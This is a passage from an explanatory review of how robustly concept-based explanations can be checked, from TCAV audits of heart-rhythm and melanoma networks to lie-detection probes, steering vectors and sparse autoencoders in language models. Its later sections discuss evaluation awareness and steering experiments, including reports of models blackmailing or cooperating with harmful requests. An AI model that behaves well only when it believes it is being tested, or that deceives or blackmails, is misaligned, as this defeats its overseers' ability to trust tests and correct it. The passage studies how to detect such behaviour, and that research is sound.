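| Irregular timing, early | + | + | 5 / 0 / 0 | Replicates |
| Irregular timing, middle | − | − | 2 / 2 / 1 | Reversal |
| Irregular timing, final | − | + | 3 / 0 / 2 | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats, early | + | + | 5 / 0 / 0 | Replicates |
| Ectopic beats, middle | − | − | 3 / 2 / 0 | Reversal |
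| Ectopic beats, final | Not significant | + | 4 / 0 / 1 | Inconclusive |
| Rhythm change, early | + | + | 2 / 3 / 0 | Reversal |
| Rhythm change, middle | + | Not significant | 0 / 4 / 1 | Replicates |
| Rhythm change, final | − | − | 2 / 2 / 1 | Reversal |

(The signs for rhythm change are hard to interpret, because the paper defines the concept as closeness to a change but labels it "distance" in its tables. A positive score for one would be a negative score for the other.)

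The control changed three of the nine results. The result for irregular timing reversed at the final depth, ectopic beats became significant there, and rhythm change lost significance at the middle depth.

A leaked diagnosis would not produce the first two changes. If the original CAVs had pointed partly towards AF, the leak should have raised their scores, and removing it should have lowered them. Both scores rose instead. Jennah and colleagues treat all three changes as a reason for more scrutiny, without saying which version is right.

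One possible explanation is that the control changed the concept. In windows without AF, irregular timing often comes from ectopic beats, so the new "irregular" CAV may partly represent ectopic beats. Another is that the CAVs came from logistic regression, which can make a CAV point away from the concept direction to cancel noise.

The final depth offers a cheap way to test the estimator. Only averaging and a classification head follow the fourth block. If that head is a single linear layer, the sensitivity along an unscaled difference-of-means CAV is

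(average AF score of irregular windows) − (average AF score of the other windows)

With all windows included, this difference should be positive, because irregular windows show AF more often and the network rarely confuses the two rhythms. The negative score would then be an error of the logistic regression. With the control in place, the same formula is clinically useful because it measures whether irregular rhythms other than AF push the network towards a false alarm.

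### Five training seeds

Jennah and colleagues then trained four more copies of the network with the same data split and settings, changing only the seed, and repeated the controlled analysis on each copy. The original network served as the reference. They counted a result as replicated if it was significant in the same direction in all five networks, and as reversed if it was significant in the reference and in at least one other network, but in opposite directions. They counted all other results as inconclusive.

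They report three replications, four reversals and two inconclusive results, but their table shows two replications, four reversals and three inconclusive results. The reference network's result for rhythm change at the middle depth is not significant, so it counts as inconclusive under the rule. The error makes little difference, because the other four networks all gave significant negative scores and the reference network's score was also negative.

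A second slip is the claim by Jennah and colleagues that a stricter rule, which requires three networks to disagree, would leave one reversal. Their table shows two, ectopic beats at the middle depth and rhythm change at the early depth. The count of four reversals also depends on which seed is used as the reference. With either of two other seeds, it would be three.

Counting how often two networks agree on the direction, whether or not the results are significant, needs no reference. Five networks make ten pairs, so the nine rows contain 90 comparisons. The directions match in 56 of them, or 62%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The matches come mostly from three rows in which all five networks agree. In the other six rows, only 26 of 60 pairs match.

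Five seeds are enough to show that reversals happen but too few to estimate how often. Even when all five networks agree on a direction, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one will disagree is 45%. With 20 networks in agreement, it would be 14%. An auditor would also want the scores themselves, because the table gives only directions and significance, and with 200 runs a "significant reversal" could be the difference between 0.52 and 0.48.

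The study appeared in the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Science and Applications*, a broad computing journal rather than a leading machine learning or medical one. A journal's name is weak evidence about a paper, but here peer reviewers missed the miscount, which also appears in the abstract. Readers can find and correct the error using the published table, and it doesn't affect the reversals. The study covers only one small network and one dataset, and Jennah and colleagues don't claim that the instability is general.

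### Different networks or unreliable explanations

A hospital that installs the reference network doesn't use the other four. If irregular timing lowers the AF score at the middle depth in one network and raises it in another, both explanations may be true, because they describe different networks. Retraining tests a claim about the training procedure, such as "networks trained this way respond to irregular timing", but it can't directly refute a claim about the network in use.

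Networks trained with different seeds can differ in ways that matter. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that small changes in training altered medical models' predictions for individual patients, although the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable. A reversal could reflect a real difference of this kind or an error in only some networks' CAVs.

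*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) studies a method that divides a prediction among the input features. The paper separates variation between equally good models from variation in one explanation method's results on the same question. Retraining a network and refitting its CAVs mixes the two. Redrawing the windows within each network isolates part of the second kind, and in the heart study that part was too small to explain the reversals. Redrawing wouldn't expose a CAV that is consistently wrong, for example because logistic regression tilts it differently in each network.

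A separate study of skin cancer networks gives some idea of which explanation is more likely. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined retrained melanoma classifiers with several methods. Besides TCAV, they used an image generator to strengthen one clinical concept step by step and measured how much each classifier's melanoma score changed. They also fitted a regression to predict the melanoma scores of real images from their concepts and colours. For each method, they compared the rankings of results from two classifiers, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

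| Method | Same architecture, different seed | Different classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.318 | 0.072 |
| Generated images | 0.883 | 0.717 |
| Regression on real images | 0.976 | 0.647 |

If retraining had greatly changed how the classifiers respond to these concepts, their responses to the generated images should have differed. The responses were similar, so much of the disagreement between the TCAV scores probably comes from TCAV itself. This isn't certain, because two networks can reach similar outputs through different internal steps, and TCAV measures one of those steps. The generator also changed more than the intended concept. For instance, turning up pigmentation raised the measured amount of blue-whitish veil more than it raised measured pigmentation. Several classifiers could respond in the same way to such a side effect.

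One weakness of the TCAV figures is that, in two of the three architectures, one of the two layers that Rahman and colleagues tested has only averaging and a linear map after it, so each run there scores exactly 0 or 1. They suggest that this partly explains TCAV's poor results in another test, where it found the right concept in 11 of 16 networks that were each trained to detect one known concept. But four of the five failures were Vision Transformers, which don't have this problem. TCAV succeeded on 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 networks, so the low agreement between seeds doesn't mean that it finds nothing.

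A network trained on shuffled melanoma labels had no true diagnoses to learn from, yet its largest TCAV effect was 83% of the typical value for classifiers trained on the real labels. TCAV counts whether the output would rise or fall as an input moves towards a concept, but ignores the size of the change, so its measured effect can be large even when the output hardly moves. The comparison includes only one network trained on shuffled labels.

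The regression's results were the most consistent across seeds, but they conflicted with the results from the generated images on which concepts mattered. The regression put most weight on vascular structures in all six main classifiers, yet increasing vascular structures in the generated images changed the classifiers' scores by only 0.29 on average, compared with 2.77 for pigmentation. Rahman and colleagues conclude that "stability alone does not show validity". They attribute part of the conflict to the generator, because increasing vascular structures also reduced other concepts, which hid some of the response.

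An auditor could lengthen and shorten the gaps between beats in a set of recordings, then run the altered recordings through all five heart networks. If the AF score rose in every network, the reversals at the middle depth would not mean that the networks respond to irregular timing in opposite ways. If the score rose in some and fell in others, the networks would differ in how they respond to irregular timing, and the hospital would need an explanation of the particular network it uses.

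How much retraining matters depends on how the explanation will be used. A hospital that will keep one network unchanged needs checks on that network, and explanations that reverse in other copies are at most a reason to trust the method less. A supplier that retrains its product every few months needs to know whether an explanation will hold after retraining, as does a researcher who wants to learn about the disease from the network. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) advises comparing the explanations of equally accurate models and reporting the spread alongside any average, so that disagreement stays visible.

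### How common such checks are

Few medical studies test robustness this thoroughly. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that use CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision, and found that almost none had checked for disagreement between layers, entanglement or dependence on position. The few exceptions had fitted CAVs at several layers. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* applied TCAV with nine concept sets to a network that detects weak pumping of the heart, but Jennah and colleagues list the study as testing only one trained model. The gap extends beyond concept-based methods. *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, a review, notes that most studies in its field don't report whether they fixed the random seed or how much performance varied between runs.

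Some recent papers do include individual checks. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* used 20 pairs of concept and control sets for polyps and for surgical instruments, with 45 images in each set. To avoid confounding the two concepts, each polyp set and its control set had 20 images each that contained instruments, and the instrument sets balanced polyps in the same way. The red triangles in Elements needed this kind of matching. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) varied the number of source images used to make each artificial example of an eye disease feature. With only one source image, the network's activations hardly separated examples with the feature from those without it.

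Random baselines have also changed how researchers interpret results. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) added chosen vectors to the activations of chest X-ray models to alter their pneumonia predictions, and compared the effects with those of 20 random vectors of the same size. In several cases the chosen vector did not clearly stand out from the random ones, so a large improvement did not count as specific to pneumonia when random vectors could produce a similar one.

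None of these studies is a regulatory approval or a substitute for one. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a method for auditing concept-based explanations of retinal images, comes closest to a general procedure. It tests explanations with altered images, added artefacts and repeated runs. It reports separate results for each concept instead of one trust score, because an explanation can be stable and still point to the wrong part of the retina. The paper says that the method provides neither clinical certification nor proof of cause.

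## The same checks on language models: probes, steering vectors and learned features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Each token has its own list of activations at every layer, and an analyst can look for concepts in these activations as in an image network. Wenkmann and Garreau also saw their 1/N pattern in a small language model, so more examples make a concept direction more stable here too. It's harder to know what the direction represents, because two sets of texts usually differ in wording, length and format as well as in the concept.

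Researchers mainly use three methods. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a concept, such as whether the model is lying, from the activations. It resembles the first step of TCAV but omits the gradient step, so it can't show whether the concept affects the output. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs to see how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns thousands of directions, known as features, from unlabeled activations. A person or another model then names each feature.

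| Method | Concept set | Control | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Texts labelled as showing the concept | Texts without it; random labels | Where the probe reads |
| Steering vector | One side of a set of paired prompts | The other side; random or unrelated vectors | Where the researcher adds the vector |
| Autoencoder feature | The texts that activate it most, which suggest its name | An untrained network; another training seed | Where the autoencoder reads |

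### Whether a probe could learn anything

A flexible probe can score well by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb from the word alone, ignoring its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it in every sentence. "Walk" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs, for example. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

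Suppose a probe has to label 1,000 test words as nouns or verbs, and 900 of them also occurred in training. On the control task, a probe that memorises perfectly gets those 900 right and guesses correctly on half of the other 100, so it scores 95%. If it scores 96% on the real task, its selectivity is 1 point. A second probe that scores 94% on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 34 points. The second probe is slightly less accurate, but its result is much better evidence that the activations represent grammar.

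Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

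The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself. Small differences in accuracy are therefore a poor reason to prefer one layer to another.

A probe may have low selectivity because it learned the control task's random labels itself, or because the activations identify each word clearly and so already contain most of what the control task needs. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

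High selectivity is easier to overinterpret. The comparison with random labels only rules out that the probe could have learned any labelling equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the target property. However, a lie probe that responds to the instruction "answer falsely" would score much higher on its real labels than on random ones and still not detect lies.

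A control task can instead target a particular confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well using position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't fully explain their performance.

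### Probes for lying under changed datasets

Recent work on deception probes mostly varies the concept set. *Rift* (2026) collected honest and lying answers from a small Qwen model on 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one of these three concept sets had an AUC of 1.0 on the other two. But all the lies followed one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

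When the wording changes too, probes often fail. Kumar (*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored above 0.96 on clean data but became fragile when the data changed. Training on examples in varied styles brought the mean AUC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4-billion and 27-billion models. Kumar concludes that the failures came from narrow training data, not from a basic limit of the probes. This is a good defence of linear probes, though a new style is an easier test than a new kind of deception.

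In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes for different kinds of deception. They built each probe from a pair of contrasting instructions, which produce the examples that define the concept. The choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance. The best single probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure comes from choosing after seeing the results, which favours probes that did well by chance, but their synthetic experiments suggest that the gain is achievable when the kind of deception is known in advance. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception they are worried about and choose a probe for it.

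A probe can fail to transfer even when the model has a general representation of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. One of them, trained on an unusual type of lying, scored only about 0.28 on five other types of true and false statements. That is well below chance, so the probe ranked the statements backwards, and reversing it would give 0.72. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, so there is a direction that works for all of them, but training on the one type of lying didn't find it.

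A probe's label can also misdescribe what the probe detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes on one new dataset and found that they differed mainly in what their training data contained. Some probes that their developers presented as deception detectors were in effect lie detectors, and lying differs from deception because a true statement can also deceive.

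### Probes for whether the model is being tested

Evaluation awareness means that a model represents that it is being tested. Safety researchers worry about it because a model might behave well only during tests. A simple probe for it is trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats, but benchmarks are often multiple-choice, so the probe may detect only the format.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the two by crossing context with format. Besides the usual benchmark tests and casual chats, it includes conversational tests and real user requests that a language model rewrote in benchmark format. Suppose a probe's average scores were as follows (the numbers are invented):

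| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Casual format | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The usual comparison of benchmark tests with casual use gives a gap of 0.7. Changing only the format moves the score by 0.6, and changing only the context moves it by 0.1, so what looks like strong evaluation awareness comes mostly from format. One weakness of the design is that the rewritten requests may carry traces of the model that rewrote them.

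*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls for format with 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task and match in style and length, but one refers to a test and the other to a user who wants help. This makes a format effect unlikely, but the resulting direction could still represent only the mention of a test, and not the recognition of a test that the prompt doesn't mention.

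A third possibility is that the answer depends on the model, as the title of *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) proposes. That paper compares layers by |AUC − 0.5|, so AUCs of 0.2 and 0.8 both count as 0.3. This measure, like the one Pahde and colleagues used for TCAV scores, hides a change of sign between layers.

### How reliably steering vectors steer

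A common way to build a steering vector is the difference of means. Researchers take pairs of answers, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't, and subtract the mean activation for the answers without the trait from the mean for those with it. They then multiply the vector by a strength λ and add it to the model's activations. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed the trait. They measured the logit of that answer minus the logit of the other at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line whose slope is the steerability. If the difference rises steadily from −3 to 3 over that range, the steerability is 2.

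For several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which means steering pushed the model away from the trait on those questions. An average can hide this: if 60% of questions have a slope of 2 and 40% have a slope of −1, the mean is still positive, at 0.8. Reporting the share of questions with a positive slope, a measure similar to the TCAV score, would reveal the split.

Some of the variation was unrelated to the trait and came from whether the trait's answer was option A or option B. Vectors often worked better with one of the two, and which one depended on the dataset. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the options when they built the vectors, so balancing the concept set was not enough to remove this bias.

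How well a trait could be steered depended more on the dataset than on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama and Qwen. Steerability under changed prompts also correlated with steerability under the original ones, at 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on separate data and used the one that worked best, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain their results. They don't show whether other layers would have given similar results.

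*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looked for ways to predict such failures. Steering worked better when the pairs' activation differences pointed the same way as the steering vector, which is their average, and when the activations for the two sides of the pairs formed separate clusters. An auditor can compute the first measure before any steering, but needs a baseline to interpret it. Each difference is part of the average it is compared with, so even 16 equally long, mutually perpendicular differences would each have a cosine of 1/√16, or 0.25, with that average. Comparing the vector with differences from new pairs would avoid this.

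*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) measured racial bias in models on a judicial task, using one vector built from dialects and another from statements of racial identity. The two vectors generally gave similar results, never opposite ones, and agreed more when their cosine similarity was higher. The exceptions involved a model for which the two vectors came from different layers.

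### Which vector makes a fair control

A steering effect means little without a comparison to other vectors of the same size. The easiest control, a vector of random numbers, is also the weakest. In a space with *d* dimensions, a random vector's cosine with any given direction is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.016 when *d* is 4,096. It barely moves the model along any direction that affects its output, so the effect of almost any vector built from real text will look special by comparison.

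*SteerCheck* (2026) compares such vectors with two stricter kinds. One kind is random but confined to the eight directions in which the activations vary most. The other keeps the pairs' differences, *d*ᵢ, and flips their signs at random:

control vector = (1/*n*) Σ εᵢ*d*ᵢ, with each εᵢ equal to +1 or −1

This preserves everything about the construction except which side of each pair shows the concept. However, *SteerCheck* notes that the result can still lie close to the original vector. Suppose each difference is the concept vector, with length 1, plus unrelated noise of length *s*. Random signs shrink the concept part to about 1/√*n* and the noise to about *s*/√*n*, so the cosine between the control and the concept is typically 1/√(1 + *s*²) in size. That is 0.7 when *s* = 1 and 0.3 when *s* = 3, however many pairs there are. If the researcher rescales the controls to full length, many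 of them will also steer the concept, forwards or backwards. The test remains valid if the signs are interchangeable, but a real effect is harder to detect.

Comparing a concept's vector with either kind of random vector cannot show whether it is nearly the same as the vector for a related concept. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarian ethics, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Prompting a model to use either framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, but steering with either vector moved both scores up or down together. The two vectors shared most of their direction, and Xu and Sun interpret this shared direction as a request to apply some ethical framework.

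Regular and irregular blood vessels had a similar problem in the melanoma study. Subtracting one framework's vector from the other's would likewise leave only what distinguishes the two. A competing concept is therefore a more informative control than noise. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with features for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features for scheming. Auditors who tested only the scheming features could have attributed the effect to scheming.

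Splitting a steering vector into parts can also show whether it combines different effects. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a blog post, used 270 pairs of prompts to build a vector for grading by a machine instead of a person. In a reader's replication, power-seeking scored 19 without steering, 33 with the vector and 24 with random noise. The reader then split the vector and got a score of 42 with only the part about who evaluates, and 13 with only the part about the criterion. The reader calls the work rushed, but if the result holds, the original vector combined two opposite effects.

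### Features from untrained networks and different seeds

A sparse autoencoder approximates each list of activations *a* as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

*a* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*w*₁ + *z*₂*w*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*w*ₘ

Each *w* is one feature's direction, and nearly all the *z* values are zero for any given token. To name a feature, a language model reads passages where the feature's *z* is high and writes a description. A common way to score the description is to test how well a language model can use it to recognise where the feature is active.

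In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether a high score shows that the network learned the feature. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. They also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token, and the scores fell close to chance.

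A random network still preserves information about which word it received, so a feature can respond only to "river", which makes its description easy to confirm. Features from the random networks concentrated on one or a few tokens, while features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Measuring this concentration revealed a difference between random and trained networks that the description scores did not show.

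Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders learn something more from trained models. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was clearer for the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found one for networks with a single layer. A feature called "the word river" in a random network may well respond to that word, so the name isn't wrong, but the scores can't show that the feature came from training.

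The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When autoencoders with 131,000 features were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. Autoencoders with a fixed number of active features (TopK) were less stable than an older type (ReLU), even at equal sparsity. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to break down the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

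Defenders of the method can reply that two autoencoders may learn different but equally valid features. Suppose a model represents dogs as *s* + *d* and cats as *s* + *c*, where *s* is shared. One autoencoder might learn the features *s* + *d* and *s* + *c*, and another might learn *s*, *d* and *c*. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but only the second has an "animal" feature, *s*. Its absence from the first doesn't mean that the model has no common representation of animals.

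This reply works for claims about what the activations contain. It helps less when an auditor claims that one named feature causes a behaviour, because an autoencoder trained with another seed may not have that feature. The auditor can train a second autoencoder, find the combination of its features closest to the original direction, and compare the effects of removing that combination and removing the original direction. If the effects match, the auditor can still make a weaker claim, about a direction rather than a feature. Good overall performance is no substitute for this comparison. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

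### Controls in laboratory reports

AI companies now use these methods in safety reports. To estimate how a model would behave if it didn't recognise a test, researchers suppress its evaluation awareness by steering and repeat the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tried this on a model whose behaviour in deployment was already known. It trained the model to use Python type hints, which are optional notes in code, during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made the model act as if deployed. Like the planted captions and timestamps, this shows that the method can work on a behaviour that researchers chose.

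Searching over layers and strengths can make a steering vector look effective by chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried eleven groups of layers at three strengths for each vector and direction, and kept the setting that produced the largest change while leaving accuracy within 5 points of normal. Without steering, the telltale behaviour appeared in 4.4% of 195 ordinary prompts. If none of the 33 settings had any effect and their results were independent, the best would still beat that rate by about 3 points by chance. A control vector should therefore get the same search.

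Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that features linked to evaluation awareness explained a small part of the variation in misaligned behaviour, even when the model didn't mention being tested. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) cites a misalignment rate of 8% under one of Anthropic's steering vectors, compared with almost none in standard tests. According to a secondhand summary, papernotes' *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, another vector eliminated all mention of testing without changing the misalignment rate. If so, two vectors for the same concept had different effects on misalignment.

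Anthropic's broader conclusion depends less on which vector is right, because the model's alignment stayed at least comparable to its predecessors' in all of Anthropic's suppression attempts. This is reassuring only if at least some of the vectors did suppress the awareness.

Anthropic ran steered versions of several tests on Claude Opus 4.6, including behavioural audits, deception tests and a biology quiz. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the report as finding modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere. Misuse might therefore be more common in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, even in real use.

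A third explanation is that the vector acts on refusal directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a vector for evaluation awareness may overlap with directions that control safety behaviour. Awareness and refusals would then both fall even if neither affected the other.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found evidence of such side effects when it repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights. This account comes from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary labelled "AI-Generated", so the details need some caution. The team built a control vector from two sentences about placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, this vector changed the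 blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but never did when steered towards "top shelf", and in that case it often stated that it was in a test.

Smith's article recommends relying less on unrelated vectors as a baseline, because they aren't neutral. But a control that produces a large effect is still useful, because it shows that a large effect isn't specific to evaluation awareness. The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under testing. To support that, a laboratory could compare the evaluation vector with many vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, matched in size, layers and strength, much like the mock concept sets for TCAV. The comparison would also have to include related vectors, such as one for refusal, because having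 a larger effect than vectors about shelves and books doesn't rule out overlap with safety behaviour.

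## How robustness checks compare with other ways of validating an explanation

A robustness check compares an explanation with other versions of itself. Researchers also validate explanations against something outside them: a scrambled copy of the network, the output after an edit, the accuracy that a set of concepts can recover, or people's ability to predict the model's behavior. These tests can catch errors that would appear in every cell of the 36-cell grid, but they miss other errors and usually require more resources.

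### Scrambling the network

An edge detector is a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture. Used as an "explanation" of a classifier, it would pass any test of repeatability because it draws the same outline every time, even though it has no connection with the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some widely used saliency maps are almost as unconnected to the classifier they are meant to explain.

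They used two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, working from the output back to the input, and compares the map with the original after each step. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot in both tests.

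Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a coarser map computed at the last convolutional layer, both passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient moves back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The result for integrated gradients depended on how similarity was measured. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The maps also stayed similar to the originals when the signs of their values were ignored, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

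A concept-based explanation can pass every robustness check without depending on what the network learned. The checks can't detect this because changing the pictures, controls or layer leaves the network's weights unchanged. Suppose an untrained network passes colour through to a middle layer more or less intact. A classifier can then separate red from non-red pictures at that layer, whoever collects the pictures. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes a similar effect, in which a linear layer trained on top of a random convolutional network does better than guessing. Crabbé and van der Schaar's region score is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside a concept's region. In this untrained network, the score for "red" and fire engines would probably be high. It would also be stable, but it wouldn't show what training added to the network.

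The TCAV score uses the gradient, which depends on the weights after the chosen layer, so scrambling those weights should change the score. One scrambled copy is not enough to test this. In a layer followed only by a linear map, each run scores 0 or 1, so a scrambled copy has about an even chance of matching the trained network by luck. An auditor could instead scramble the network 20 times with different random weights. If all 20 copies score near 1, the score comes from the pictures or the architecture. If about half score near 1 and half near 0, the score depends on the weights, but an extreme score doesn't distinguish the trained network from untrained ones, which also produce extreme scores.

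Later work has made the test less convincing as a way to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that scrambling a network's top layers only mildly affects some of its activation patterns. A clean, faithful explanation should therefore still partly resemble the original, while a noisy one changes more and scores better. A map of fresh random numbers would pass perfectly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the pictures and the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

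Scrambling a model's weights is now more useful for setting a baseline than for ranking. Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of autoencoder features often score about as well for scrambled language models as for trained ones. When they compared several ways of scrambling, copies with random weights that matched the trained weights' mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely, on several measures, than the model's own weights from before training did. The researchers suspect that the scale of the weights explains this. An auditor should therefore preserve the scale when scrambling, because otherwise a changed score may only reflect larger or smaller activations.

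Scrambling the model's weights requires permission to overwrite them but no training. Shuffling the training labels requires the training data and a full training run, so few outside auditors can do it.

### Editing the concept

An intervention test changes the concept and measures what happens to the output. The auditor can edit the input, for example by painting over a zebra's stripes, or edit the activations. For activations *a* and a CAV *v* of length 1, removing the concept gives

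*a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*

which is the smallest change that brings the activations' component along *v* to zero, as Li, Jin and colleagues derive in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024).

For text, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a benchmark from human edits. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change one aspect of each (food, service, ambience or noise) while keeping the rest the same. The result was 15,089 texts, each checked by five other workers. In 99% of the edits, most of the checkers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. The effect of an edit on a model is then simply

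effect = output(edited review) − output(original review)

The next table shows the average effect, in stars, of changing an aspect from negative to positive. The model is BERT, trained to predict the star rating.

| Aspect | Effect on readers' ratings | Effect on BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT seems to give service and ambience more weight than readers do, although the two averages may cover different subsets of the reviews. An auditor could learn this without looking inside the model.

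Abraham and colleagues then tested how well explanation methods, including TCAV, predict the effect of each edit. A simple baseline did best. It finds another real review with the same aspect labels as the edited one and takes the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original. Only two other methods, neither of them TCAV, matched it on any of the three error measures.

The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage because the adapted version ignores whether the edit made the food better or worse. Suppose one edit improves the food and another makes it worse, so that the true effects are opposite, but the sensitivities at the two reviews are almost the same. If *c* is the cosine between the sensitivities and the first effect, the two cosine errors are 1 − *c* and 1 + *c*, which average 1 however good the CAV is. TCAV could therefore do poorly even if its CAVs point the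 right way. Its poor result does show that an auditor who wants to know the effect of a particular change should measure it, or at least compare the outputs for matched real examples.

The usual objection to intervention tests is that an edit may change more than the concept or produce an input the model would never encounter. Even the workers who edited the reviews often rewrote a large part of the text. In the melanoma audit by Rahman and colleagues, generated images with stronger pigmentation also showed more of another clinical feature. Covering part of a photograph creates an unfamiliar picture, and the output may change only because the picture is unfamiliar. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes one remedy, which is to retrain the classifier after each removal. This makes the altered pictures familiar, but the test then examines a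 series of new classifiers instead of the original one.

Edits to activations have the same problem. Suppose two activations are equal for every real picture, and the class score is

*a*₁ + 5 × max(0, *a*₂ − *a*₁ − 1)

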